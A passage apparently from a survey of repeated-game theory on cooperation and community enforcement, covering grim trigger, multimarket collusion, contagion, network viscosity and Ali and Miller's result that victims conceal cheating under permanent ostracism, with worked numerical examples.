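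The initial sacrifice can take other forms, such as an expensive gift that costs the giver more than it is worth to the recipient. Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, calls it a "bond", a period of reduced utility at the beginning of each relationship. She points out that two people who have just met would both be better off skipping the bond, so long as everyone else still insisted on it. If every pair skipped it, people could start again with a new partner without any sacrifice, and cooperation would collapse.

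Uncertainty about strangers can prevent this. If some people in the pool are myopic and cheat whenever they can, two new partners have their own reason to start with a small deal, since it limits what either can lose while they learn about each other. Ghosh and Ray give the example of lenders who make a small "testing loan" to a new client. They show that if the pool contains enough myopic people, the caution that suits each pair deters cheating as well as any social rule could. Ray concludes that it is the myopic people who make cooperation possible, because they make starting a new relationship less attractive.

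### Failures that look like cheating

Grim trigger does no harm if nobody ever has to carry it out, but a partner may be unable to tell an accident from shirking. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel facing uncertain demand. Each firm sees the market price but not its rivals' output, so a low price may mean either weak demand or secret overproduction. In their model, the firms respond to a low price by competing for a limited time, then return to colluding. They do this even though they know nobody has cheated, because otherwise each firm would gain by cheating.

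The effort example shows what accidents cost. Take partners who meet monthly with a discount rate of 0.5 a year, so that λ/r = 24. Suppose that a tenth of their joint projects fail visibly although both partners worked, and that every project fails if one of them shirks. Let a still be each partner's average gain when both work, and a² the gain from shirking. If the partners end the relationship with probability s after each failure, the highest effort that they can sustain is:

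a = 0.9s/(r/λ + 0.1s)

Grim trigger ends the relationship after the first failure (s = 1). It supports an effort of 6.35, compared with 24 if there were no accidents. The relationship lasts ten meetings on average, and its future is worth 44.8 to each partner. If the partners instead end the relationship with probability 0.42 after each failure (s = 0.42), they can sustain an effort of only 4.5, but the relationship lasts 24 meetings on average and its future is worth 54 to each.

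Grim trigger therefore still supports the highest effort, but the partners are better off with a more forgiving rule, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* calls "tolerant grim trigger". Instead of tossing a coin, the partners can suspend cooperation for a fixed time after every failure, with the same effect. The tolerance they need depends on how often accidents happen. In the effort example, grim trigger remains the best rule if accidental failures occur in fewer than r/λ, or about 4%, of meetings, because the relationship then seldom ends by mistake.

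A tolerant threat can ignore weak evidence of cheating instead of punishing every suspicious result lightly. The partners in the example see only success or failure, but a cartel can distinguish a slightly low price from a very low one. In a 1992 passage quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), Pearce explains why it is usually better to reserve a severe punishment for the strongest evidence. To deter cheating, a milder punishment would also have to follow weaker evidence, which is worse at separating cheats from honest firms that have had bad luck.

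## How punishment by third parties raises the limit

Two traders can exceed the two-party limit if a trader who cheats also stands to lose other people's business, but not by threatening each other more severely. The most favourable case is *public information*, a benchmark in which everyone learns at once of every act of shirking. Suppose traders then practise *permanent ostracism*, in which those who learn that a trader has cheated never deal with that trader again but go on dealing with one another.

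### A market with several buyers and sellers

In the market that Ali and Miller study, each of B buyers trades with each of S sellers, and every pair meets at the same rate λ. A buyer who withholds one payment saves p, as before, but now loses his future gains from all S sellers. A seller who fails to deliver saves c(q) and loses her future gains from all B buyers. With public information, the constraints are:

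- buyer: p ≤ S(λ/r)(q − p)
- seller: c(q) ≤ B(λ/r)(p − c(q))

The same steps as in the two-party case turn these into p ≤ [Sλ/(r + Sλ)]q and c(q) ≤ [Bλ/(r + Bλ)]p, so the limit is:

c(q)/q = [Sλ/(r + Sλ)] · [Bλ/(r + Bλ)]

Each factor has the same form as β but uses a higher meeting rate. A buyer with S sellers meets them at a total rate of Sλ, so the first factor is the present value to him of one unit received at his next meeting with any seller.

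In the first running example (c(q) = q²/2, λ = 1, r = 2), having two buyers and two sellers raises both factors from 1/3 to 1/2 and the limit from 2/9 to 1/2, at a price of 1/4. At that limit, the buyer would save 0.25 by shirking and lose future gains worth the same amount, as would the seller with 0.125. The joint gain per meeting rises from 0.198 to 0.375.

| Buyers | Sellers | Most that a pair can trade | Price at that limit |
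|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 (efficient) | 0.70 to 0.71 |

Four traders can do more business per meeting as two buyers and two sellers than as three buyers and one seller. A lone seller has a lot to lose if her customers hear that she cheated one of them. But each customer deals only with her, and she would stop serving a customer who cheated her even without third-party punishment, so the buyers' factor stays at 1/3. The limit never exceeds 2/3, however many customers she has.

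In the table, extra partners bring extra business. If each trader instead makes one deal a year in total, spread over all partners, the limit on each deal under ostracism stays at 2/9 for any number of partners. Under bilateral enforcement it falls to 0.08 with two partners each and to less than 0.005 with ten, because each pair meets less often.

Bilateral enforcement is even weaker when the remaining partners can make up for a lost one. Çelebi (2023), in *Substitutability in Favor Exchange*, models people who do each other favours that several of them could provide. Each additional relationship is worth less than the one before, since it matters only when nobody else can help. Someone with many relationships therefore loses little by ruining one, but a great deal if everyone cuts them off.

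### Partnerships in a group

In the second running example, a partner who shirks at effort a gains a². If n people all have partnerships with one another, the shirker now loses n − 1 relationships:

a² ≤ (n − 1)(λ/r)a

When third parties also punish shirking, the highest effort that n people can sustain is a = (n − 1)λ/r. If λ = r, three people can sustain effort 2, while a pair can sustain only 1. At effort 2, a shirker in the group of three gains 4 but loses two relationships worth 2 each, so the loss exactly offsets the gain.

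Ostracism shrinks the group, so the innocent members have to reduce their effort too. If Carol cheats, Ann and Bob are left as a pair and can sustain only an effort of 1. Ann used to gain 2 per meeting with each of two partners and now gains 1 per meeting with one, so her average income falls by three quarters. She still has no reason to work with Carol, because she expects no effort in return. She would have a reason to hide Carol's cheating from Bob, but she can't because information is public.

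Ali and Miller prove that no equilibrium in which partners always work can exceed this limit. The argument is the same as for a pair, except that a shirker can lose more relationships. If ā is the highest effort that any pair makes, a partner who shirks at ā gains ā² and loses at most n − 1 relationships worth (λ/r)ā each, so ā cannot exceed (n − 1)λ/r.

The proof allows effort to differ between pairs and to change over time. It also makes no assumption about how news spreads. Slow or dishonest reporting can lower the limit but can't raise it.

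### One temptation at a time

In these formulas, adding partners multiplies the loss from cheating, because every partner punishes it, but leaves the gain unchanged. Meetings come at random moments in continuous time, so the chance that a trader meets two partners at the same instant is zero, and the trader is only ever tempted to cheat one partner at a time.

Suppose instead that the two buyers and two sellers all meet on market days, which come at rate λ, and that each trader deals with both partners simultaneously. A buyer who is going to lose both sellers anyway may as well cheat both. His constraint becomes:

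2p ≤ 2(λ/r)(q − p)

The twos cancel here and in the seller's constraint, so the limit returns to 2/9, the same as for a pair trading alone. In the group of three partners, the constraint becomes 2a² ≤ 2(λ/r)a, and the limit on effort falls from 2 back to 1.

Çelebi notes that this difference in timing explains a well-known negative result. Jonathan Bendor and Dilip Mookherjee showed in 1990 that multilateral enforcement can't improve on bilateral enforcement when relationships are symmetric and separable, meaning that the payoff from one doesn't depend on the others. In their model everyone plays with everyone else in every period, and the result doesn't hold if each player meets only one partner per period.

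In intermediate cases, someone has m partners and meets them in separate groups of k. Shirking on a whole group gains them ka² but ends all m relationships, so the limit on effort is (m/k)(λ/r). A person with ten partners who meets them five at a time can sustain twice the effort of an isolated pair.

The limit depends on how many people a trader can cheat before the others find out. A buyer who visits stalls one after another can cheat only one seller if news of the unpaid bill reaches the next stall before he does. If news travels slowly, he can cheat several sellers, even if he meets them on different days.

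### Firms that meet in several markets

Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, reached the same conclusion about simultaneous temptations when they studied collusion between firms that compete in several markets. If the markets are identical and separate and the firms are alike, the threat to retaliate in every market adds nothing, because a firm that means to cheat will cheat in all of them. The threat helps when one market has *slack* (the future loss from cheating exceeds the gain) and another does not.

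Suppose there are two markets, each worth 1 per period to the firms in it as long as they keep prices high. A firm that undercuts its rivals takes the whole profit for one period, after which nobody in that market earns anything. With discount factor δ, a firm with a share s of the profit keeps to the agreement if s/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, so it needs a share of at least 1 − δ. Two firms can therefore collude if δ is at least 1/2, and three can if it is at least 2/3. At δ = 0.6, collusion is possible in a market with two firms but not in one with three.

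Suppose the two firms from the first market also operate in the second, alongside a third firm that operates only there. The third firm needs 0.4 of the profit, which leaves 0.3 for each of the others. Each of these two would gain 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 by undercutting in both markets, but would lose future profits worth 1.5 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.2, so collusion just holds in both. If both markets had the same three firms, collusion would still require a discount factor of 2/3.

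A buyer and seller who can choose the size of their deal usually have no enforcement slack to support other traders' deals, because they can use it to trade more with each other. Slack remains where deals come in fixed sizes or where a pair already trades as much as it wants to.

Linking identical markets can still help sustain cooperation if the value of profit in one depends on profit in the other. Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, argues that taxes, managers' incentives and imperfect financial markets tend to make extra profit worth less to a firm when its profits are already high. Cheating in two markets at once then brings less than twice the benefit of cheating in one, and losing the profits from both does more than twice the harm of losing those from one.

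For example, suppose a firm values its total profit at its square root. In each of two identical markets, it earns 8 per period by colluding, 17 in a period when it cheats, and nothing afterwards. If cheating in one market ends collusion only there, the firm needs a discount factor of at least 0.46 to resist cheating in one of them. If cheating in either market ends collusion in both, 0.31 is enough, even though the markets are identical.

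### Networks in which no pair could cooperate alone

A strong relationship can also support a weak one between different people. Lippert and Spagnolo (2011), in *Networks of relations and Word-of-Mouth Communication*, extend the pooling argument to people linked by several relationships. An earlier version of the paper, Lippert and Spagnolo (2004), *Networks of Relations*, covers the case in which everyone observes everything, all partners meet in every period, and the stakes are fixed. In the model, each person's net gain from a relationship is the value of cooperating minus the value of cheating and losing that relationship. If the net gain is positive, the person would keep their word even if the relationship stood alone.

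With full information, all the relationships in a network can survive if each person's net gains add up to more than zero. Suppose Ann's net gain is 3 with Carol and −2 with Bob, Bob's is 3 with Ann and −2 with Carol, and Carol's is 3 with Bob and −2 with Ann. One partner in every pair would cheat, so none of the three relationships could survive alone. But if any cheating ends all three, each person's net gains total 1, so no one cheats and all three relationships survive.

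This depends on the circle being closed. If Ann and Carol don't deal with each other, Ann's only relationship is with Bob, where her net gain is −2, so she cheats him. Bob then has only Carol, and he cheats her. Lippert and Spagnolo call this an "end-network effect" and compare it to how a known last round undoes cooperation in a finite game. They see it as support for the sociologist James Coleman's claim that parents have more power over their children if they know the parents of their children's friends.

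In theory, a line of trading partners can sustain cooperation if those at its ends would lose more than they gain by cheating, but Lippert and Spagnolo argue that this would not work in practice. Suppose Bob and Ann would cooperate anyway, and only the threat of losing Ann keeps Bob honest with Carol. If Bob cheats Carol but keeps cooperating with Ann, Ann can infer that he expects their relationship to continue, since otherwise he would have cheated her too. Both gain by continuing, so Ann has little reason to carry out a threat to leave for good.

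If every relationship in the network could survive alone, linking them adds nothing in this model. Ali and Miller get a different result, and they attribute the difference to this model's simultaneous meetings and fixed stakes, under which community enforcement helps some relationships but not all. When partners meet one pair at a time and choose their stakes, community enforcement can help every relationship, even in a group of identical pairs.

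### Temptations that vary

Linking relationships can improve cooperation when temptation fluctuates, even if partners meet at the same time and their relationships are identical. Li and Powell (2018), in *Multilateral Interactions Improve Cooperation Under Random Fluctuations*, study people who play many copies of the same game in every period, with conditions that vary independently across copies. They mention the farmers of Shasta County in California, who deal with one another over water, fences, controlled burns and the volunteer fire department.

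Suppose two neighbours share a task on which each usually gains 1 by shirking, but gains 11 in one period out of ten. Constant cooperation would have a future value of 4.5 to each. Because this is less than 11, the threat of losing cooperation on this task alone can't prevent shirking when the temptation is 11. The best they can do is excuse each other at those times and cooperate in 90% of periods.

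If the neighbours have ten such tasks and three are unusually tempting, a neighbour who shirks on all of them gains 3 × 11 + 7 × 1 = 40. The two can agree to work on all ten tasks in periods when at most three are unusually tempting, and to suspend all ten when more are. Suspensions occur in about 1.3% of periods, so the agreement has a future value of about 44, which is enough to deter shirking. The neighbours now cooperate in almost 99% of periods instead of 90%. They could do better by suspending only some of the tasks when too many are tempting.

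Li and Powell prove that, as the number of copies grows, only the average temptation matters, not the greatest. If the average gain from shirking is less than the future value of cooperating, people with enough copies can cooperate nearly all the time. If the average gain is greater, no number of copies is enough. In the example the average is 2, so a future value only slightly above 2 per task would suffice if the neighbours shared enough tasks.

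The argument holds only if the temptations don't all rise together. If a drought makes every farmer want to take more than their share of the water and leaves nobody time for fences or fire duty, sharing many tasks gives them little protection.

### When third countries should punish a broken trade agreement

Governments usually set tariffs against several partners in the same period, so they can break several agreements at once. *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation* (Maggi, 1999) uses a three-country model to examine what the World Trade Organization (WTO) can add by informing third countries of violations, given that it can't enforce agreements directly.

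The model has three countries, and each pair trades goods that the third neither buys nor sells. A tariff benefits the importing country at the exporter's expense, so every government would impose one if it chose only once, although all three countries would be better off with free trade. In each pair, Maggi calls the country that would lose less from a trade war the more powerful one. The countries form a circle in which each imports more from the partner on its right and exports more to the partner on its left. Each is therefore more powerful than the partner on its right and less powerful than the one on its left.

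With bilateral enforcement, only the injured country retaliates by going back to high tariffs, while with multilateral enforcement both of the offender's partners do. If power is balanced within each pair, multilateral enforcement supports no more trade than bilateral enforcement, because a government that expects both partners to retaliate will break both agreements. If power is unbalanced, sanctions by third countries support more trade.

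In the extreme case, three countries form a triangle in which each imports only from the partner on its right. If one country raises its tariff, that partner can't retaliate because it imports nothing from the offender, so bilateral enforcement can't support any tariff cut. With multilateral enforcement, the partner on the left, which does import from the offender, can raise its own tariff in response.

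Maggi's model has linear demand, which makes it easy to work out how much this matters. Let each country's tariff without an agreement be 1, and let the discount factor be 0.5:

| Arrangement | Lowest tariff the countries can sustain |
|---|---|
| Bilateral retaliation | 1 |
| Bilateral retaliation, with payments from exporter to importer | 0.64 |
| Sanctions by both partners | 0.2 |

The payments in the second row help, but governments can withhold them too. The importer keeps its tariff low to receive a payment next period, and the exporter pays to get a low tariff the period after. The importer's gain from raising its tariff can therefore be at most δ² times the exporter's loss. The two-party limit for a buyer and a seller contains δ² for the same reason. With sanctions by both partners, each country keeps its own tariff low to get a low tariff on its exports next period, so the limit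 contains δ instead of δ².

Third countries need not punish as severely as the victim. If a government breaks its agreements with both partners, each retaliates as a victim, so third-country sanctions matter only when it cheats one partner and not the other. Maggi shows that full retaliation by the victim and limited sanctions by the third country support the same tariffs as full retaliation by both. The third country need not act when a weak country cheats a strong one. If governments sometimes mistake an innocent policy for a violation, and punishing harms a third country slightly more than it harms the victim, the best third-country sanctions are the lightest ones that still work.

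In Maggi's model, a government cannot escape sanctions by refusing to cooperate with an investigation, as long as the institution can publicise the refusal and other countries treat it as a violation.

Trade between different pairs of countries is rarely as separate as the model assumes. A country that loses one export market can often sell more to the others, so losing one of two markets hurts it less than half as much as losing both. In that case, sanctions by several countries have an advantage even if power is balanced. Trading blocs are another reason for such sanctions. If members would lose more from a breakdown within the bloc than is needed to keep them cooperating there, they can use the excess to support agreements with outsiders.

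It is hard to establish whether such threats have affected governments' behaviour. Maggi acknowledges that WTO members had never explicitly imposed multilateral sanctions, but notes that an effective threat need never be carried out. He lists eight disputes between 1949 and 1995 in which a powerful government gave way to weaker ones. Britain agreed to comply in 1961 after Brazil complained about British banana tariffs, and the United States withdrew limits on textile imports a few months after Costa Rica complained in 1995. Maggi suggests that the strong governments feared for their reputation with other members.

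He calls this evidence anecdotal, and he chose the cases because the stronger side backed down. A large country may also give up a small quota because it gains little from the quota or because its own importers oppose it. The disputes are consistent with pressure from third countries, but they can't show how much of the compliance that pressure caused.

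## When outsiders learn of cheating only by being cheated

Ostracism works only if somebody tells Carol that Ann cheated Bob. Suppose instead that each trader sees only their own dealings and partners don't exchange news. Carol then learns that something is wrong only when somebody cheats her.

Third parties can still punish Ann if Bob passes the harm on. Under *contagion*, a victim of cheating stops cooperating with everybody. Ann cheats Bob, Bob shirks when he next meets Carol, and Carol then shirks on both of them. Ann loses Carol's cooperation as well as Bob's, although Carol never finds out what Ann did. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation in this way even if its members know only their own experience.

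### Contagion among strangers

In the version of Kandori's model that Pei (2023) presents in *Lecture 16*, an even number of strangers form new random pairs every period and play a prisoner's dilemma of fixed size. Matching is anonymous, so Bob could not single Ann out for revenge even if he met her again. Everyone cooperates at first, but anyone who defects or is matched with someone who defects will defect from then on.

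Suppose four people have a discount factor of 0.9. Each earns 1 when both partners cooperate and nothing when both defect. A defector earns 1.2 against a cooperator, who loses l. If Ann defects against Bob, the two meet again in the next period with probability 1/3. Otherwise each meets one of the two who still cooperate, and after that all four defect. Ann's total discounted payoff is about 2.2 if she defects and 10 if everyone cooperates forever, so she has no reason to defect first.

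But Bob may not want to spread it. Suppose he meets Carol, who still cooperates. If he defects, he earns 1.2 and nothing afterwards. If he cooperates, he earns 1 and has a one-in-three chance of meeting her again next period, when he could defect and earn 1.2. That chance is worth 0.36 today, so cooperating gives him 1.36. But his partner may instead be Ann, in which case he loses l by cooperating. Weighing the two cases, Bob prefers to cooperate if l is below 0.32, so a threat that relies on him to defect is then not credible.

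Kandori solved this by assuming that l is large enough to make cooperating too risky for a victim. Pei points out that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, instead made the punishment milder. At the end of each period, a public random draw may trigger an amnesty, after which everyone cooperates again. In the example, a 63% chance of an amnesty makes Ann indifferent between cooperating and starting a breakdown. For Bob, holding back now preserves only 0.13 of future gains, less than the 0.2 he gets by defecting at once, so he defects however small l is.

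This works in groups of any size because one more defection does less damage once a breakdown is under way, when many of the people it would reach will soon stop cooperating anyway. If a person is indifferent about defecting when everyone else cooperates, a victim strictly prefers to defect, knowing that somebody already has. Ellison also showed that sufficiently patient players can do without the public draw. They can split their trade into, say, ten separate games, each played every tenth period, so that a defection in one game doesn't affect the other nine and its consequences arrive later. Camera and Gioffré (2013), in *A tractable analysis of contagious equilibria*, derive closed-form expressions for what people earn once a breakdown has begun, which makes choices like Bob's easier to check.

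A large population hinders cooperation less than one might expect. Wolitzky (2022) notes in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that the number of defectors grows exponentially at first. When nearly every defector meets a cooperator, their number almost doubles each period, and ten doublings turn one defector into about a thousand.

Contagion works only if victims gain by shirking themselves. A customer who receives bad goods from one seller gains nothing by refusing to buy from the next, who is probably honest. Pei describes a more elaborate scheme by Joyee Deb and Julio González-Díaz for such markets, in which customers delay punishment until they can believe that many others have also encountered cheating.

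### Ann, Bob and Carol

Regular partners who choose their own stakes are in a different position. In the second running example, suppose each pair among Ann, Bob and Carol meets at rate λ and works at effort a. If Ann cheats Bob, she gains a² at once. If she then reaches Carol before Bob does, she can cheat her too and collect a + a². The probability that neither has met Carol by time t is e^(−2λt), so today's value of one unit received at such a meeting is:

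∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) · λe^(−2λt) dt = λ/(r + 2λ)

Ann therefore stays honest with Bob if:

a² + [λ/(r + 2λ)](a + a²) ≤ 2(λ/r)a

Solving for the highest effort gives the limit that Ali and Miller report:

a = (λ/r) · (r + 4λ)/(r + 3λ)

With λ = r = 1, this limit is 1.25. At that effort, Ann would gain about 1.56 from cheating Bob and expect another 0.94 from Carol, for a total of 2.5, which is what her two relationships are worth. Public information would raise the limit from 1 to 2, so contagion provides only a quarter of that increase.

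Greater patience does not close the gap. The contagion limit is never more than a third above the two-party limit, whatever the values of λ and r. Ann has an even chance of reaching Carol before Bob does, however often the three meet. She therefore cheats 1.5 times on average and loses two relationships, so the contagion limit is at most 2/1.5, or 4/3, of the two-party limit.

After Ann has cheated him, Bob has good reason to shirk on Carol if their effort is 1.25. He gains 1.56 by shirking and gives up future cooperation with her worth at most 1.25, so the two could never have sustained that effort without Ann. At an effort of 0.3, he would rather keep working if he were sure that nobody had cheated Carol yet. Shirking at once would gain him 0.09, while working honestly at one more meeting would preserve a chance to cheat her later worth 0.13. But partners who work at only 0.3 do not need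 contagion, because each pair can enforce that effort alone.

Ali and Miller prove that this holds more generally in groups where everyone deals with everyone else. Partners at their limit are indifferent about shirking as long as everyone cooperates. Ellison needed an amnesty to create this indifference. Victims strictly prefer to shirk, however far they believe the breakdown has spread.

Contagion adds even less to trade between buyers and sellers. In the first running example, suppose two buyers each deal with the same two sellers. If a buyer withholds payment from one seller, the breakdown reaches his other seller only after the first seller fails to deliver to the other buyer and that buyer withholds payment from the second seller. With λ = 1 and r = 2, the cheat's chance to take a free delivery from the second seller before then has a present value of 5/16 of a delivery. His constraint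 is p + (5/16)q ≤ q − p, or p ≤ (11/32)q, and the seller's is c(q) ≤ (11/32)p. They can trade 0.236, compared with 0.222 for an isolated pair and 0.5 under public information.

### How quickly the breakdown returns to the cheat

The breakdown's route matters because each extra step gives the cheat more time. Ali and Miller measure the delay by *viscosity*. This is the present value to Ann, just after she cheats Bob, of receiving one unit if she meets a given other partner before the breakdown reaches that partner. In the three-person group with λ = r = 1, viscosity is 1/3. When viscosity is higher, the breakdown reaches other partners more slowly, so the group can sustain less effort.

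Six people with two partners each could form a circle or two separate triangles. In the circle, four other people must meet in the right order before the breakdown reaches the cheat's other neighbour, and the limit on effort is 1.008. In the triangles, the limit is 1.25. If the six stood in a line, cheating one neighbour would never affect relations with the other, and the limit would stay at 1.

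Ali and Miller's main theorem extends this comparison to all networks in which nobody has more than d partners. None supports more cooperation than a *clique*, a group of d + 1 people who all deal with one another. In a clique, Bob deals directly with all of Ann's other partners, so the breakdown can reach each of them in one step. Their formula gives these limits when λ = r = 1:

| People in the clique | Effort under bilateral enforcement | Effort under contagion | Effort under public information |
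|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.92 | 9 |
| 100 | 1 | about 19 | 99 |

Larger cliques sustain more effort, but the shortfall from what public information would allow is also larger. When λ = r = 1, someone who cheats in a clique of ten can expect to cheat nearly two more partners before those partners stop cooperating. Because these opportunities come later, they are worth about as much as 1.6 immediate ones.

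The theorem compares a credible equilibrium in the clique with every Nash equilibrium in the other networks that meets the restriction described below, including those that rest on empty threats. However, the November 2013 draft ends partway through the proof that no other network with the same maximum number of partners has viscosity as low as the clique's. The intuition is strong, and *Trust in Cohesive Communities* (Balmaceda and Escobar, 2013) also finds that fully connected groups are best in models where people learn about cheating from their direct contacts.

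Ali and Miller find that when relationships are costly to maintain, everyone should still deal with everyone if each additional partner costs no more than the last. If costs rise faster than the number of partners, a clique of intermediate size can be best. People may form too few relationships for the group's good, since a new link that completes a circle also helps to keep others honest.

Wolitzky (2012), *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*, finds a similar role for the speed of news in a model of people who contribute to a common project. If everyone is equally well observed, the network matters only through a single number, the expected number of people who have learned of a deviation after each period, summed over all periods with less weight on later ones. In an example with 101 people and a discount factor of 0.9, each can sustain a contribution of 321 if they stand in a circle and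 see only their neighbours. If everyone sees everyone, each can sustain 8,100, far more than the efficient contribution of 2,500.

Ali and Miller's theorem covers only equilibria that are *stationary* on the path, meaning that partners behave the same way at every meeting until somebody cheats. This excludes an arrangement in which Carol works harder with Ann if Carol has recently met Bob. Ann would then have more reason to be honest with Bob, because after cheating him she could cheat Carol only before Carol next met Bob, when the effort at stake would be low.

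Wolitzky gives an example in which varying effort helps. Player 2 sees player 1's effort in half of all periods, and player 3 never sees it, but players 2 and 3 always see each other's. With constant effort, player 1 can be induced to contribute at most 0.25. Player 1 can be induced to contribute 0.2505 if player 2 contributes more for two periods after seeing player 1 contribute in an even-numbered period, and player 3 copies player 2 one period later. Player 1 cares about what follows when player 2 is watching, and in that case expects a sustained reward from player 3. Player 3 does not know whether player 2 was watching, so he expects to contribute less on average and is willing to copy player 2.

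The gain is only 0.2%, but Wolitzky found the best arrangement too complicated to calculate. He proved that constant effort backed by grim trigger is best when everyone knows who has observed whom, but that result does not apply to Ann's group because she does not see when Bob and Carol meet. So 1.25 is the highest constant effort, and a more complicated arrangement might exceed it.

### One mistake and the whole group stops

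Contagion punishes innocent traders such as Carol, who loses both her relationships after Ann cheats Bob. She and Bob could still sustain an effort of 1 as a pair, and both would gain if they could agree to resume cooperating at that level.

A breakdown can also start by accident. Suppose each pair meets once a year and 1% of deals fail although both sides acted in good faith. An isolated pair has such a failure about once a century. A clique of ten has 45 meetings a year and about one failure every two years, while a clique of 100 has almost one failure a week. Under permanent contagion, the first failure eventually ends all cooperation in the group.

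Ellison's amnesty was partly a reply to this objection. It makes contagion temporary, so if mistakes are rare enough, patient people still cooperate in almost every period. But the stakes in his model are fixed, so patient players usually have more incentive to cooperate than they need, and the punishment can be softened without reducing cooperation. Partners who have raised their stakes to the limit have no such slack, and Wolitzky notes in his survey that they can make cooperation more robust only by cooperating less.

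In the three-person example, public amnesties considerably reduce the effort that the three can sustain. Suppose amnesties arrive at random at a rate of μ per year. A cheat then loses cooperation only until the next amnesty, so r + μ replaces r in the formula for the limit. With one amnesty every five years on average, the highest sustainable effort falls from 1.25 to 1.03. If amnesties come more often than about once every four years, the three can sustain less effort than a pair that relies on permanent grim trigger.

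Amnesties also fail against people who always cheat. They can restart cooperation after occasional independent mistakes, but a habitual cheat sets off another breakdown straight away. Wolitzky's survey describes a result that he and Takuo Sugaya proved for anonymous populations in which each person has a small, independent chance of being such a cheat. As the population grows, average payoffs in every equilibrium fall towards those of universal defection, however patient people are. In a population of 10,000 with a 1% chance each, the number of habitual cheats is typically about 100, give or take 10. One more defector is hardly noticeable, so an ordinary person could defect at every meeting with little effect on how others behave.

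If people recognise one another, pairs who meet often can use bilateral enforcement. But Sugaya and Wolitzky get the same negative result when the population is so large that each pair seldom meets. Each person sees only one partner's conduct per period, so checking on everybody takes about as many periods as there are people. By then, any reward or punishment comes too late to matter. Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that cooperation becomes possible again if partners can gossip about everyone else's standing.

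Another response is to keep the damage local. Balmaceda and Escobar study *contagion-free* equilibria, which no single mistake can destroy. In their two-sided model, only groups that aren't fully connected must give up some cooperation to contain the punishment. But their groups have an information network, and people who learn of cheating only by being cheated have none.

Recent work also adds information rather than relying on contagion alone. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) lets players who see only their neighbours' actions send them free messages. After one player deviates, the prescribed behaviour remains optimal for a wide range of beliefs about what others have done, so punishment need not fail when a victim doubts that the breakdown has spread. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), each person has one dealing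 when young and one when old, and only the second partner sees a record, which is a single bit about the first dealing. Contagion would not deter cheating there, because nobody lives long enough to be hurt by a breakdown they started.

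## Why victims hide cheating under permanent ostracism

Contagion harms Carol because nobody can tell her that Ann cheated. If Bob could tell her, the two of them could shut Ann out and go on working together. When information is public, this permanent ostracism doubles the effort that the three can sustain. Earlier models of ostracism mostly assumed that news of cheating spreads without anyone reporting it, either because everyone sees everything or because each person carries a label that changes automatically from "innocent" to "guilty". Ali and Miller (2016) ask whether Bob would want to tell Carol, and find that he would not.

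### What Bob gains by keeping quiet

Ann, Bob and Carol play the effort game as before, but partners now talk before they choose their stakes. One partner, chosen at random, speaks first, and the other replies. Each can disclose or leave out any past meeting they know of, including those they have only heard about, but can't invent or misdescribe one. Ali and Miller allow omissions but not lies, because lies would give people even more ways to mislead each other. Ruling out lies also means that Ann can't dispute Bob's account.

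If Bob always reported what Ann did, Ann could cheat Carol only by reaching her before Bob did, just as under contagion. The highest effort that would keep Ann honest would therefore again be 1.25 when λ = r = 1. But Bob is now supposed to tell Carol about Ann and keep working, rather than shirk on Carol as he would under contagion.

Suppose Ann has cheated Bob, and he now meets Carol. She speaks first and mentions no trouble with Ann. Bob can do one of two things:

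- **Tell her.** They shut Ann out, and as a pair they can sustain an effort of only 1. Bob gets 1 now and future cooperation worth another 1, for a total of 2.
- **Keep quiet.** Carol believes that Bob still has Ann's cooperation to lose, so she works at 1.25. Bob shirks and gets 1.25 + 1.25² = 2.81. Carol will never work with him again, but he is still 0.81 better off.

Let a̲ be the two-party limit, λ/r. Bob tells the truth only if:

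a + a² ≤ a̲ + (λ/r)a̲ = a̲ + a̲²

The left side is Bob's payoff if he hides Ann's cheating and shirks, and the right side is his payoff if he reports it and works. Since a + a² rises with a, the condition holds only if a ≤ a̲. Even an effort of 1.01 is too high, because Bob would then get 2.03 by keeping quiet. He reports honestly only if the three work no harder than a pair could on its own, and at that level they don't need his reports.

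Bob hides Ann's cheating to keep Carol's trust, not to protect Ann or avoid her revenge. The prospect of losing Ann's cooperation helped keep him honest with Carol. Once Ann is shut out, he has only Carol to lose, and by reporting Ann he would let Carol know that she can trust him less. Ali and Miller describe this as a loss of "social collateral".

Punishing concealment doesn't solve the problem. In slides for a 2016 talk on the paper, Ali and Miller treat obvious concealment as an offence in itself. But by the time Carol finds out what Bob hid, he has already shirked on her and given up her cooperation.

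Contagion therefore sustains more effort than a punishment aimed only at Ann. Bob's temptation to shirk on Carol helps contagion spread, whereas ostracism works only if he resists that temptation. Lippert and Spagnolo found a related problem in their model with fixed stakes. Wolitzky explains in his survey that people who see cheating have no incentive to tell others if contagion is permanent, but can have one if it is temporary.

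### The theorem and its proof

Ali and Miller's theorem covers every equilibrium with three features:

- Innocent people disclose everything they know to partners they believe to be innocent.
- If two partners still believe each other innocent after talking, they agree on positive stakes and both work.
- Innocent people shirk forever on anyone they know to have cheated.

In a permanent ostracism equilibrium, nobody's expected payoff exceeds what bilateral enforcement would give them. This holds for groups of any size and however the guilty behave. It also holds if partners change their stakes over time, choose them at random, or raise them for someone who discloses more. With ten people and λ = r = 1, public information would allow an effort of 9 and contagion would allow 2.92, but permanent ostracism allows only 1.

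In a group of more than three, one act of cheating may not be enough to make a victim shirk. Suppose Ann, Bob, Carol and Dave work at 1.05, and the three innocent members would work at 1 if one person's cheating became known. If only Ann has cheated Bob, he keeps two partners and gets a payoff of 3 by reporting her. If he hides it and shirks on Carol, he gets 2.15 at once and can expect at most another 0.72 from reaching Dave before Carol does, for a total of at most 2.87, which is less than he gets by reporting Ann.

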